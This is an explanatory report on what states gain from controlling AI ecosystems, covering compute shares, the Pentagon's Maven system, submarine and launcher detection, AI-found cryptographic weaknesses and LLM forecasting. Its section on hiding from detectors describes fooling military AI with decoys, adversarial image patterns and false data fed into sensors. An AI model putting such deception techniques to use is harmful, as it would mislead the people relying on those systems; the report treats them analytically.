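# What states gain from controlling AI ecosystems: situational awareness, predictive governance, decision speed and innovation

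## What it means for a state to control an AI ecosystem

An AI ecosystem consists of the chips, data centres, models, data and skilled people that produce and apply artificial intelligence, along with the institutions that use it. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but the United States and China control most of the infrastructure behind it, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026). A state controls an ecosystem when it can direct it and decide who may use it, through ownership, law or pressure on firms. Analysts of international security ask whether such control brings an asymmetric advantage, one that rivals cannot match soon or at similar cost. The possible advantages are seeing more of what others do, forecasting better, deciding faster, and turning computing power into discoveries and economic strength.

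Civilian technologies have shifted the balance of power before. The marine chronometer, a clock that keeps accurate time at sea, let navigators work out their longitude. *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), describes it as a product of commercial navigation that exposed nations once safe from European navies, though the British state had an interest from the start, and Parliament offered a prize for finding longitude in 1714. The electric telegraph let mid-nineteenth-century governments command distant forces in near real time. Anyone who bought a chronometer could sail with it, but telegraph messages crossed cables that somebody else could cut, as Britain did to Germany's overseas cables within hours of entering the war in 1914. Some AI models are like the chronometer in this respect, because they circulate as files that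 anyone can copy, while others are like the telegraph, because they run only in their makers' data centres.

### The layers and who holds them

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, down to helium and networking hardware. Six broader layers are enough to show where power lies.

Chips come first because they determine a country's compute, the computing power available to train or run AI models. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and chips designed by the American company Nvidia supply over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The United States thus leads in design but manufactures little at home. The think tank AEI estimates that it makes roughly 10 per cent of the world's chips of all kinds and consumes about a quarter. China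 has its own AI chips, chiefly from Huawei. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection from the research group Epoch AI, estimates Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, measured in compute.

AI chips need data centres to house, cool and power them. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, by Stanford HAI's count. That count includes both large and small facilities, so comparing the largest sites is more informative. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), which draws on Epoch AI's data, reports that China had three of the sixty or so largest AI data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

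The gap in electricity is much narrower. ARI's *The Weakest Link* puts the electricity use of American data centres in 2024 at 184 to 231 terawatt-hours, and that of Chinese ones at about 140. At this layer, a state can mostly help by getting data centres opened sooner. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt American data centre and found that opening a year late would cost more than $500 million over its life, which is more than doubling its electricity price would cost. Permits and grid connections therefore matter more than tax breaks. American allies have fallen far behind in building data centres. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less computing power than a single Amazon site in Indiana, built for the AI developer Anthropic.

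A country's chips and the buildings that house them together determine its share of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, which leaves some 18 per cent for everyone else. The American share is rising, and reached 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a report published in Taiwan. The same report says China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but they are weaker models, so counting chips overstates its computing power. Other writers put the American advantage over China at about seven to one or nine to one, which suggests that these figures are imprecise.

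Models are the layer that users interact with. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* counts forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. A chart by Poleg, with data to August 2026, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train the frontier models in Epoch AI's database. Chinese models trail the best American ones by months, a much smaller gap than the one in compute. One explanation, from RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), is that even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models, so a country with much less can still build a competitive one. Having less compute limits the country later, when it wants to run the model widely and try many other approaches.

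Data is harder to assign to a country, because much of what models learn from is public text that any developer can copy. But a state can keep its own records to itself, such as satellite images, tax files and military sensor logs. Governments do pay attention to data. In the 117 policy documents behind Liu and Turobov's report, four of the report's 137 elements account for about a third of all references to specific elements, and two of those four are data governance and national datasets. A third of the elements are not mentioned at all.

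According to Segal, China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, but the United States is better at attracting them. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, writes that Chinese researchers move to America partly for the salaries and partly for the compute, which lets them run larger experiments, so a lead in chips also helps a country attract talent.

The last layer consists of the ministries, armies, firms and laboratories that use AI. They differ in adoption capacity, which is the ability to change training, procedures and organisation enough to use a technology well. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, described lacking this capacity to Pruet and colleagues as having a feast in front of you, "but your jaw is wired shut, you can't eat." No table of national shares covers this layer, and this is a serious gap because all the other layers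 depend on it for their effect.

### Owning, governing and denying

A statement such as "the United States holds 72 per cent" does not identify the owners. Governments own very little. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Segal notes that the US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025, compared with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. Most frontier developers rent the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*, so the owners do not do all the computing.

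The American government instead has jurisdiction, meaning legal authority over the firms that own the layers. Jurisdiction can apply to a country's firms or to activity on its territory, and the two often don't coincide. Liu and Turobov link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the supply chain, but activity on Swiss soil to only one. Vietnam has one position through its own firms and four on its territory, including chip assembly and testing. They stress that neither kind of link establishes government control.

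A state may have full jurisdiction over a firm and still not get its cooperation. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon were in dispute over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while, according to Segal, its Claude model was supporting American military operations in Iran. The US government could punish its supplier more easily than it could direct it. Segal thinks China is better placed to direct its firms because the Communist Party sets long-term strategy and steers private companies towards it, though he acknowledges that the interests of the party and the companies do not always overlap.

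Denial is the power to keep others from using a layer, and a state can have it without owning or hosting that layer. American export rules, for example, limit who may buy advanced chips made in Taiwan. These rules work because AI has chokepoints, meaning suppliers or services that others cannot easily replace. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) wrote in *AI and Geopolitics* that AI lacked the chokepoints of nuclear non-proliferation and that computing power was widely available. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, judges that chip production has since become a binding constraint on the growth of compute and that this scarcity gives the United States more leverage. A state can also deny access to models, as the United States did with its June 2026 order against foreign access to Anthropic's. Companies have some of this power themselves, and Segal warns that they could cut off a weaker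 state in a dispute over taxes or content rules.

If foreign suppliers can cut off a country's AI, its control depends on how much would keep working without them. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes measuring this by dividing the compute a nation controls by all the compute it uses, so a country that uses ten units and controls eight scores 0.8. It proposes a matching ratio for frontier models and compares both to airpower, where a country that buys its fighter jets abroad may have a strong air force and still depend on the seller. Clancy and Naugle call the measures notional, and it is hard to score cases such as an American data centre full of Taiwanese-made chips, which runs independently day to day but relies on Taiwan for replacements.

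### Four advantages and the loop between them

Situational awareness is the ability to perceive what is happening, understand it and anticipate what comes next. States already collect more images, signals and shipping records than their analysts can review. AI can review more of them, and a state with its own compute can use models to analyse secret material without showing it to a foreign supplier.

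Predictive governance means using data and models to anticipate events and acting before they occur. A health ministry might move vaccines before an outbreak, or a treasury might build reserves before a shortage. The gain depends on whether the forecast is right and whether someone can act on it.

Decision speed is how quickly a state completes the decision cycle, the repeated sequence of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. Software can speed up interpretation and draft options. A state benefits when it completes a cycle before its rival does.

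Innovation at scale means using compute to run more experiments, and more AI systems doing research, than others can. It could have the largest effects, but they take the longest to appear because a new material or sensor designed on a computer still has to be manufactured.

These advantages can reinforce one another. For example, a navy's models might detect unusual loading at a rival's ports. This raises the forecast chance of a blockade, so the government reroutes its merchant ships a week earlier than it otherwise would. Researchers then learn from the outcome which signals were useful and build better models and sensors, which improve later observation. If this cycle repeats often enough, a small initial lead could grow.

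Mistakes also spread through these connections. If the loading was routine, the rerouting may alarm the rival into moving its fleet, which would make the mistaken forecast look correct. Each link also depends on an institution to carry it out. For example, a government that takes a month to approve a rerouting gains little from a forecast that arrives a week early.

### OpenAI's framework and its two measures

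Pruet and colleagues describe three pathways by which AI could affect relations between states, and pose an open question about each. The first is force and deterrence, where they ask how much AI will speed up militarily important science. They give the example of undersea sensing. Missile submarines deter only while they stay hidden, and if AI made sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, navies in 2040 would face detection technology that planners had not expected for generations. The second pathway is the resources behind national power, where they ask how unequal compute translates into unequal strength, for instance whether a nation with ten times its adversary's compute makes discoveries at a decisively faster pace. The third is understanding the environment, where they ask whether AI will shorten how long states can keep secrets. Awareness, forecasting and decision speed fall mainly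 under this third pathway, while innovation belongs to the other two.

All four authors work for OpenAI, which sells frontier models and stands to gain if governments come to see compute as a foundation of national power. They interviewed senior national security figures, many of them former officials, and their paper is more cautious than OpenAI's interest would suggest. They acknowledge that a nation could weaken itself by investing too much in the wrong kind of AI. They also wrote in February 2026 that AI output at the scale then available had not yet changed the foundations of any nation's power, either because the models fell short or because nobody had found the right methods.

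Their most practical contribution is a pair of proposed measures. *National Inference Compute* is the sustained rate at which a country can deliver model output of a given quality, for example in tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) per day. This differs from a count of chips because better hardware and software get more output from the same nominal computing power. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw compute grew 2.6-fold. *Compute Mobilization Latency* is the time between a policy decision to harness computing for a national purpose and when that capacity is online.

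An invented example shows why a state would want to know both. Country A can produce 90 trillion tokens a day and Country B 30 trillion, of equal quality. In a crisis, each government decides to take over a third of national capacity, so A will get 30 trillion a day and B 10 trillion. B's data centres already have secure links to its ministries, so the takeover takes 10 days. A has to renegotiate contracts, fight a lawsuit and move its models onto secure networks, which takes 60 days.

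By day 60, B has produced 500 trillion tokens for the crisis and A has produced none. A then gains on B by 20 trillion tokens a day and draws level on day 85. If the crisis ends before then, B will have produced more tokens for it, despite having only a third of the compute. In general, if A diverts *a* tokens a day after a delay of *L*<sub>A</sub> days, and B diverts *b* after *L*<sub>B</sub>, the totals meet on day (*aL*<sub>A</sub> − *bL*<sub>B</sub>) / (*a* − *b*). Doubling A's diverted capacity would move that day from 85 to 70, while halving its delay instead would move it to 40.

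Pruet and colleagues give no values for real countries, but the same worry arises with the United States and China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, takes the American compute advantage over China to be about nine to one, and lists among the objections to relying on it that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. By Parrack's figures, a leading American developer has only about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. To concentrate it, the American government would have to gather it from cloud companies and their many customers, most of whom would be using it for something else.

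## Situational awareness: how AI finds, tracks and infers what rivals conceal

In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel, recalls that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Both figures appear in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. They are rough and come from people with a stake in automation, but they illustrate the problem that the Pentagon set out to solve in 2017 with Project Maven, which Cukor led.

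Google was an early partner in the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested against military work. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, took over as the main contractor. The project now includes many separate AI efforts. Its main product is the Maven Smart System (Maven), a software platform that gathers intelligence onto one map, where users can plan and order strikes.

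### From sensor to alert

Situational awareness starts with sensors, which turn physical traces into data. Cameras record reflected light and thermal cameras record heat. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from radio echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. Receivers pick up radio and radar transmissions. Every sensor has gaps. A receiver can't detect a vehicle that keeps radio silence, and a low-orbit satellite is overhead for only a few minutes at a time. Using many kinds of sensor covers some of these gaps. In 2024 Maven drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly.

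The next step is detection, in which a computer-vision model scans an image and scores how closely each part resembles, say, a missile launcher. The operator chooses the score above which the software reports a find. A lower threshold catches more launchers but also flags more civilian lorries by mistake. Maven draws a yellow box around each possible target in a satellite or drone feed, and a person then confirms or corrects the label. Detection depends heavily on data that states keep to themselves, because a model learns to recognise a rival's launcher from pictures of it, and few of those are public.

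A detection shows where something was at one moment. Tracking links detections over time, so users can follow one vehicle instead of seeing hundreds of unconnected detections. The software uses the vehicle's last position and speed to predict where it should be next, looks for a new detection near that point, and corrects the prediction. After a long gap between detections, several vehicles may fit the prediction equally well, and the software can easily continue the track with the wrong one.

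Fusion combines different sources. Suppose an image shows a truck in a wood and a receiver places a missile unit's radio within two kilometres of it. Neither reveals much alone, but together they suggest a launcher. The software first has to work out that the truck and the radio belong together, which requires matching clocks, coordinates and file formats from machines that different companies built for different purposes. Before Maven, analysts sometimes did this with printouts from separate terminals. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems.

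Maven's users all see the same live map, which also shows friendly forces and civilian populations, so a commander and an analyst in different countries do not have to reconcile two versions. Any mistake on the map, such as a mislabelled truck, also reaches every user.

Finally, software can alert people when the picture changes, for example when vehicles leave a garrison overnight. Alerts save the most labour, but analysts who rely on them may never look at what the software failed to flag, and may lose the skill to notice it. Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, advised the US Air Force to plan for this loss, for instance by building datasets on which analysts can practise recognising useful information.

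### What language models and scale have added to Maven

Computer-vision models identify objects but not what those objects are doing. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, told the journalist Katrina Manson that large language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. Users can ask Maven questions in ordinary language. Palantir's documents also list tools for analysing uploaded files and building assistants that use an organisation's own data.

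One of these tools handles foreign disclosure, the slow legal process of deciding which intelligence an ally may receive. It keeps a searchable library of the rules and sends out approved products automatically. Faster disclosure helps allies that use American intelligence, though Washington can also stop sharing it, as it did with Ukraine in 2025.

The evidence for what language models add comes mainly from former officials and from Palantir's demonstrations and unpublished documents. One demonstration showed features that the company was still planning. None of these sources measures how often a model's inferences about an adversary's intentions are correct.

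Growth in the number of users is better documented. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September. Mazol linked the increase to the war with Iran. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps gained wider licences on 1 October. NATO also uses the platform. These numbers show that the American military has the capacity to adopt such a system widely, but not that its users see more accurately. Officials also say Maven helped to strike 13,000 targets in Iran, but that total does not show how many were what the analysts believed them to be.

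Maven also shows how little of a country's AI ecosystem may be available for secret work. The United States has most of the world's compute, yet Mazol called compute one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges, because the department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. It has asked Congress to fund government-owned, contractor-run data centres. Models were scarce too, and until 2026 Maven's language features ran only on Anthropic's Claude, the first frontier model on classified networks. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, it could not easily switch. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said it had been "single-threaded on one vendor", and that preparing a model for classified systems takes a lot of work. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks.

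Some obstacles have nothing to do with AI. Maven is part of a larger Pentagon plan to connect sensors and commanders across all the services. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the plan still had no guiding framework. It also found that the services were duplicating each other's work and that rules limited data sharing.

### Hiding from a better finder

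Maven's users have mostly watched opponents with far weaker technology. A capable rival would adapt to being watched, and could use AI to do so. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), by Burdette and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, treats hiding versus finding as one of four contests that AI will change. It recommends that the American military use AI for deception as well as detection.

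ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* sets out the argument that AI may thicken the fog of war. It describes hypothetical "fog of war machines", software that manages deception across a whole battlefield. These could direct swarms of physical and electronic decoys, send fake radio traffic, and move real forces while no satellite is overhead. They might also reveal some real units on purpose to confuse the enemy further. Past deceptions, such as the phantom armies before D-Day, often depended on a few talented amateurs. Software could plan deception continuously and adjust it as the enemy reacts.

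Decoys can protect missile launchers even from a detector that recognises most of them. Suppose a country hides 100 launchers among 900 decoys, and its rival's detector accepts 90 per cent of the launchers and 20 per cent of the decoys. The detector picks out 90 launchers and 180 decoys, so a third of its finds are real. If the country then builds better decoys, of which 60 per cent pass, the detector picks out the same 90 launchers but 540 decoys, and only one find in seven is real. The detector recognises launchers as well as before, but the rival must now strike 630 places instead of 270 to hit the same 90 launchers. In general, with *L* launchers and *D* decoys, a detector that accepts a share *p* of the launchers and *q* of the decoys produces finds of which a share *pL* / (*pL* + *qD*) are real.

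The rival's best answer is sensor fusion. Suppose it adds a thermal camera with the same error rates and counts only the objects that both sensors accept. If the sensors err independently, the results change as follows.

| Decoys that pass each sensor | Sensors that must agree | Launchers found | Decoys accepted | Share of finds that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| 60% | 1 | 90 | 540 | 14% |
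| 20% | 2 | 81 | 36 | 69% |
| 60% | 2 | 81 | 324 | 20% |

A second sensor helps a great deal against crude decoys and much less against good ones. With it, the rival also misses nine launchers that it would otherwise have found. The assumption that the two sensors err independently is also optimistic. If the decoys contain heaters, the 540 that fool the camera could all fool the thermal sensor too. The share of real finds would then fall to 13 per cent, which is worse than with one sensor.

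Burdette and co-authors at RAND also point out that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse data it does not have. If no sensor observes a launcher moving, more compute will not recover the missing data. Their mathematical argument is weaker. They argue that information fusion is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the problem grows. For example, if three sensors each report ten objects, there are about 13 trillion ways to match them all up. But NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and a fusion system needs only a good answer. Delivery companies plan good routes every day, although finding the best route is also NP-hard.

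Researchers have shown that small, carefully designed patterns can make an image model misread what is in front of it. But a RAND study found that such attacks pose less risk to the American military than academic work implies, because the attacker has to know a lot about the model and get the pattern into the right place. According to the study, cheaper and simpler tricks often work better, and combining data from several sensors offers further protection. A rival trying to hide equipment will therefore usually do better with netting and dummy vehicles than with patterns aimed at a particular model.

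*To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that China's military trains troops in what it calls "counter-AI warfare". They learn to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data into an opponent's systems. They also practise noticing when their own machines are wrong. In a 2019 War on the Rocks article on fog of war machines, Geist and Blumenthal suggested that a military could also add the telltale flaws of faked data to its genuine signals, so that an enemy's fake-detector would reject them.

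Deception can also succeed when the enemy sees almost everything. Modern War Institute's *Timeless Lessons from Cannae to D-Day* recounts how Hannibal destroyed the Romans at Cannae in 216 BC, although they had almost all of his army in view, because they misread what it was doing. Small Wars Journal's *Deception on the Transparent Battlefield* (2025) describes the deception behind the American bomber strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. One group of bombers flew west over the Pacific, where amateur aircraft trackers noticed it, while the real strike force flew east. Iran had no system like Maven, so its surprise is weak evidence of how a better-equipped state would have fared. But a model that had correctly identified every aircraft in the western group would still have misled its users about where the attack was coming from.

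All this weakens the link between compute and awareness. A state with ten times its rival's compute can examine every image sooner and in more detail, but a rival with cheap decoys can lower the value of each find. However, decoys have to move, emit signals and receive visits from fuel trucks, or their routine will give them away, and AI is good at noticing such routines. *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, a 2021 Australian defence paper, sums this up as "find and fool": AI finds things in clutter better and faster than people do, but opponents can fool it.

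### Submarines and mobile missiles

The hardest targets are the nuclear weapons that states hide so they can retaliate after an attack. Some writers expect AI to expose these weapons, and physics allows a rough test of that claim, at least for submarines.

Light and radio waves do not travel far through seawater, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. They can also look for the small disturbance that a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. Pruet and colleagues point to long-standing efforts to use AI to separate this magnetic signal from background noise and combine it with other signals. AI might also help discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea. Pruet and colleagues report that nobody had confirmed such a breakthrough by February 2026.

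Even a large improvement in magnetic detection would add only modest range, because the disturbance weakens with the cube of distance, so a signal is one eighth as strong at twice the distance. If AI let a detector pick out signals ten times weaker, its range would grow by the cube root of ten, or about 2.15 times. If each detector reached 500 metres, covering a patrol area of a million square kilometres would take about 1.3 million of them, ignoring depth and overlap. With the tenfold improvement, each would reach about 1,080 metres, reducing the number needed to some 270,000. The navy would still have to build, power and maintain this enormous network at sea while the other navy tried to disable it. Navies also already reduce the magnetism of their hulls.

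Public evidence suggests that AI is improving the search for submarines, but not that submarines can no longer hide in the oceans. AI could do more by combining many weak clues or by speeding up the invention of a sensor nobody has thought of yet, though neither effect has been measured.

Mobile missiles are easier to see because they drive on roads, but they move, so the age of the information matters most. If a satellite photographs a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour and an analyst reaches the image two hours later, the launcher could be anywhere within 80 kilometres, an area of about 20,000 square kilometres. If software finds the launcher in the image within a minute, the launcher can have moved less than 700 metres, and the area is about 1.4 square kilometres. Roads and hills would shrink both areas. AI removes the delay between taking a picture and understanding it, but it does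 not shorten the wait for the next picture, which depends on how many satellites and drones a state can keep over the area.

The record of finding mobile launchers before AI is poor. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, but a survey for the US Air Force later found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed any. Pilots had probably hit decoys and ordinary trucks. Today's sensors and software are much better, but there is little public evidence of how well they find launchers whose crews are trying to hide them, so there are no real measurements to compare with the example of the 900 decoys. An attacker might also need near-perfect results. The detector in that example misses ten launchers however good its fusion is, and ten surviving nuclear missiles would be enough to deter most attackers.

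### Inferring what nobody has photographed

Much of what states conceal is information rather than objects. Pruet and colleagues distinguish social secrets, which are facts about people (such as a cabinet's war plans), from technological secrets, which are facts about the physical world or mathematics (such as a trick in weapon design or a method for breaking a code). Security guards and locked safes protect the two very differently.

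A government protects a social secret by controlling who knows it, but the people who carry out a plan leave traces. Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser, told Pruet and colleagues that enemies could find American forces "because we have patterns in the way we do operations". Software can combine such traces. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a neighbour is secretly preparing to attack. The army then cancels leave, hospitals collect extra blood, and railways clear their schedules. If these signs are respectively five, four and three times as likely before an attack as in normal times, and each arises independently, together they multiply the odds by 60 and raise the chance to about 55 per cent.

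This calculation assumes that the three signs occur independently, but a large exercise could produce all of them at once. The second and third signs would then add almost nothing to the first, which alone gives a chance of about 9 per cent. The software has to account for which signs share a cause, and there are too few past examples of secret war preparations to train it to do so. An adversary who knows which signs a rival watches can also fake them. Pruet and colleagues raise the possibility that AI might one day approximate what leaders said behind closed doors without any spy or leak, but they describe this as an extreme limit.

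Technological secrets are weak in a different way, because anyone clever enough can discover the same fact without stealing it. British intelligence invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, and kept it secret for years. American academics then discovered it independently and published it. An AI that is good at mathematics could rediscover many such secrets.

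The same ability can make a rival harder to watch. Satellites can photograph the test range that a new missile needs, but a discovery made inside a data centre may leave nothing to see from outside. AI could therefore help a state uncover other countries' technological secrets while hiding how many it has found.

### HAWK and the December 2026 findings

By July 2026, AI had helped find a weakness in HAWK, a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains that an international team, including researchers at the university and a Dutch national research institute, designed HAWK to withstand future quantum computers. Experts had reviewed it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses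 with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography, found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that finding a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would allow a faster attack, and the model found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, about 67 million times fewer. Larger versions remained impractical to break. But the designers would have had to double the key size to restore the intended security, and HAWK's small size had been much of its appeal.

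Anthropic announced a second result at the same time, a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's stored and transmitted data. The attack covers seven of the cipher's ten rounds of scrambling and needs an impossible amount of data, so it threatens nobody. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on the blog Cryptography Engineering, judged the two results very different in quality. The HAWK attack is also easier to check, because it runs on a computer and either recovers the key or fails. Two researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence in the AES attack, which the model had devised in a week. A state that wants to exploit such discoveries will need mathematicians to verify them as well as compute to produce them.

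Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its research in June and gave advance copies to the American government and to companies before publishing it on 28 July. Since nobody was using HAWK to protect anything, the early notice had little intelligence value. On 5 December, however, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for resisting quantum computers. They had reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

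Other reports suggest that the government had months of notice. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that private talks began in the summer and that Google was involved to a lesser extent. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American government systems. The public learned something only on 2 December, when the agency urged operators of national security systems to change their encryption faster (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

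Accounts conflict over what the government asked for in the meantime. The New York Times, citing unnamed people, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but attributes it to the Trump administration and says it is unclear whether every company complied. Barrett (2026) noted on 8 December, in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, that the NSA had since disputed the reports. The companies' joint statement did not announce a pause.

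Regardless of the dispute over the pause, the companies confirm that the American government learned of the weaknesses before other countries' citizens, and probably before their governments. A state with such notice can replace its own vulnerable systems first. It could also try to decrypt foreign messages that it had recorded earlier but could not read at the time, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". There is no public evidence that the United States has done this with the new findings. But the possibility gives a codebreaking agency a reason to delay disclosure, and other governments cannot check whether it did.

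The extent of the NSA's access to unreleased models is less certain. Defense One (2026) reported in August that an agency official had mentioned many conversations with frontier companies, without saying whether any had given the agency access to an unreleased system. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines such models more thoroughly than the public knows. In this case the companies came forward themselves, but a host government can also require early notice. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report ordinary software flaws to its industry ministry within two days.

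Hosting the laboratories therefore gives a state a fragile advantage in learning technological secrets. American intelligence officials reportedly fear that China could steal the research, and the companies are largely responsible for their own security. A rival might also reach the same results without stealing anything, because the mathematics is the same everywhere. Anthropic and OpenAI stressed that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such work, and they plan to replace the vulnerable cryptography in their own systems by mid-2027. If finding the next weakness costs about as much as the $100,000 HAWK attack, any government with a comparable model could afford to look for it.

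## Predictive governance: forecasting events and acting on the forecasts

From late 2021, American intelligence agencies warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. The warning was accurate and gave Washington months to plan sanctions and send weapons. But several European governments doubted it, and Russia invaded anyway. Predictive governance can fail because a state forecasts badly or because it finds no useful way to act on a good forecast.

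AI now helps a great deal with forecasting. There is less evidence about acting on the forecasts, and most of it concerns how governments treat their own citizens rather than how they outdo rival states.

### Scoring forecasts

A single forecast is hard to judge. If a ministry gives a coup a 20 per cent chance and the coup happens, the ministry may have been wrong or just unlucky. With many forecasts, it can check its calibration: whether events it gave a 20 per cent chance happened about a fifth of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

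A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who gives every country the same long-run average risk of war will be right on average but won't help anyone decide where to send mediators. A useful forecaster also needs what *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) calls resolution, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the ones that don't.

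The Brier score measures both qualities at once. It is the mean of the squared difference between the forecast probability *f* and the outcome *o*, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*f*<sub>i</sub> − *o*<sub>i</sub>)²

Here it is for three invented forecasts.

| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank raises interest rates | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
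| Two states sign a treaty by June | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Coup within the year | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The mean is 0.41 / 3, or about 0.137. Lower scores are better, with a perfect forecaster scoring 0 and someone who always answers 50 per cent scoring 0.25. Squaring the difference penalises overconfidence heavily. If the forecaster had given the treaty 90 per cent, the score would have risen to 0.287, worse than answering 50 per cent every time.

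Brier scores are only comparable on the same questions, because some questions are easier than others. For example, in 87 per cent of country-months (one country in one month), nobody dies in the kinds of conflict that researchers track. A forecaster who knew only this average and gave every country a 13 per cent chance of such deaths every month would score 0.113, which is better than the 0.137 above.

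### AI against the best human forecasters

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested twelve language models on 464 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, giving them summaries of recent news. The questions concerned events after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. OpenAI's o3 did best on the main set of questions, with a Brier score of 0.135. Most models were overconfident. GPT-4.1, for instance, was well calibrated for probabilities up to about 70 per cent, but much less accurate above that.

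Lu concluded that human experts were still far ahead, with a score of 0.0225. But that score is the experts' median across questions, while o3's is a mean, which is affected much more by the few forecasts that went badly wrong. The experts' mean was 0.157 on the 157 questions they answered, no better than o3's score on the full set. On a second, smaller set, the experts averaged 0.122 and the best model 0.131. Lu's data therefore do not support the large gap Lu reports.

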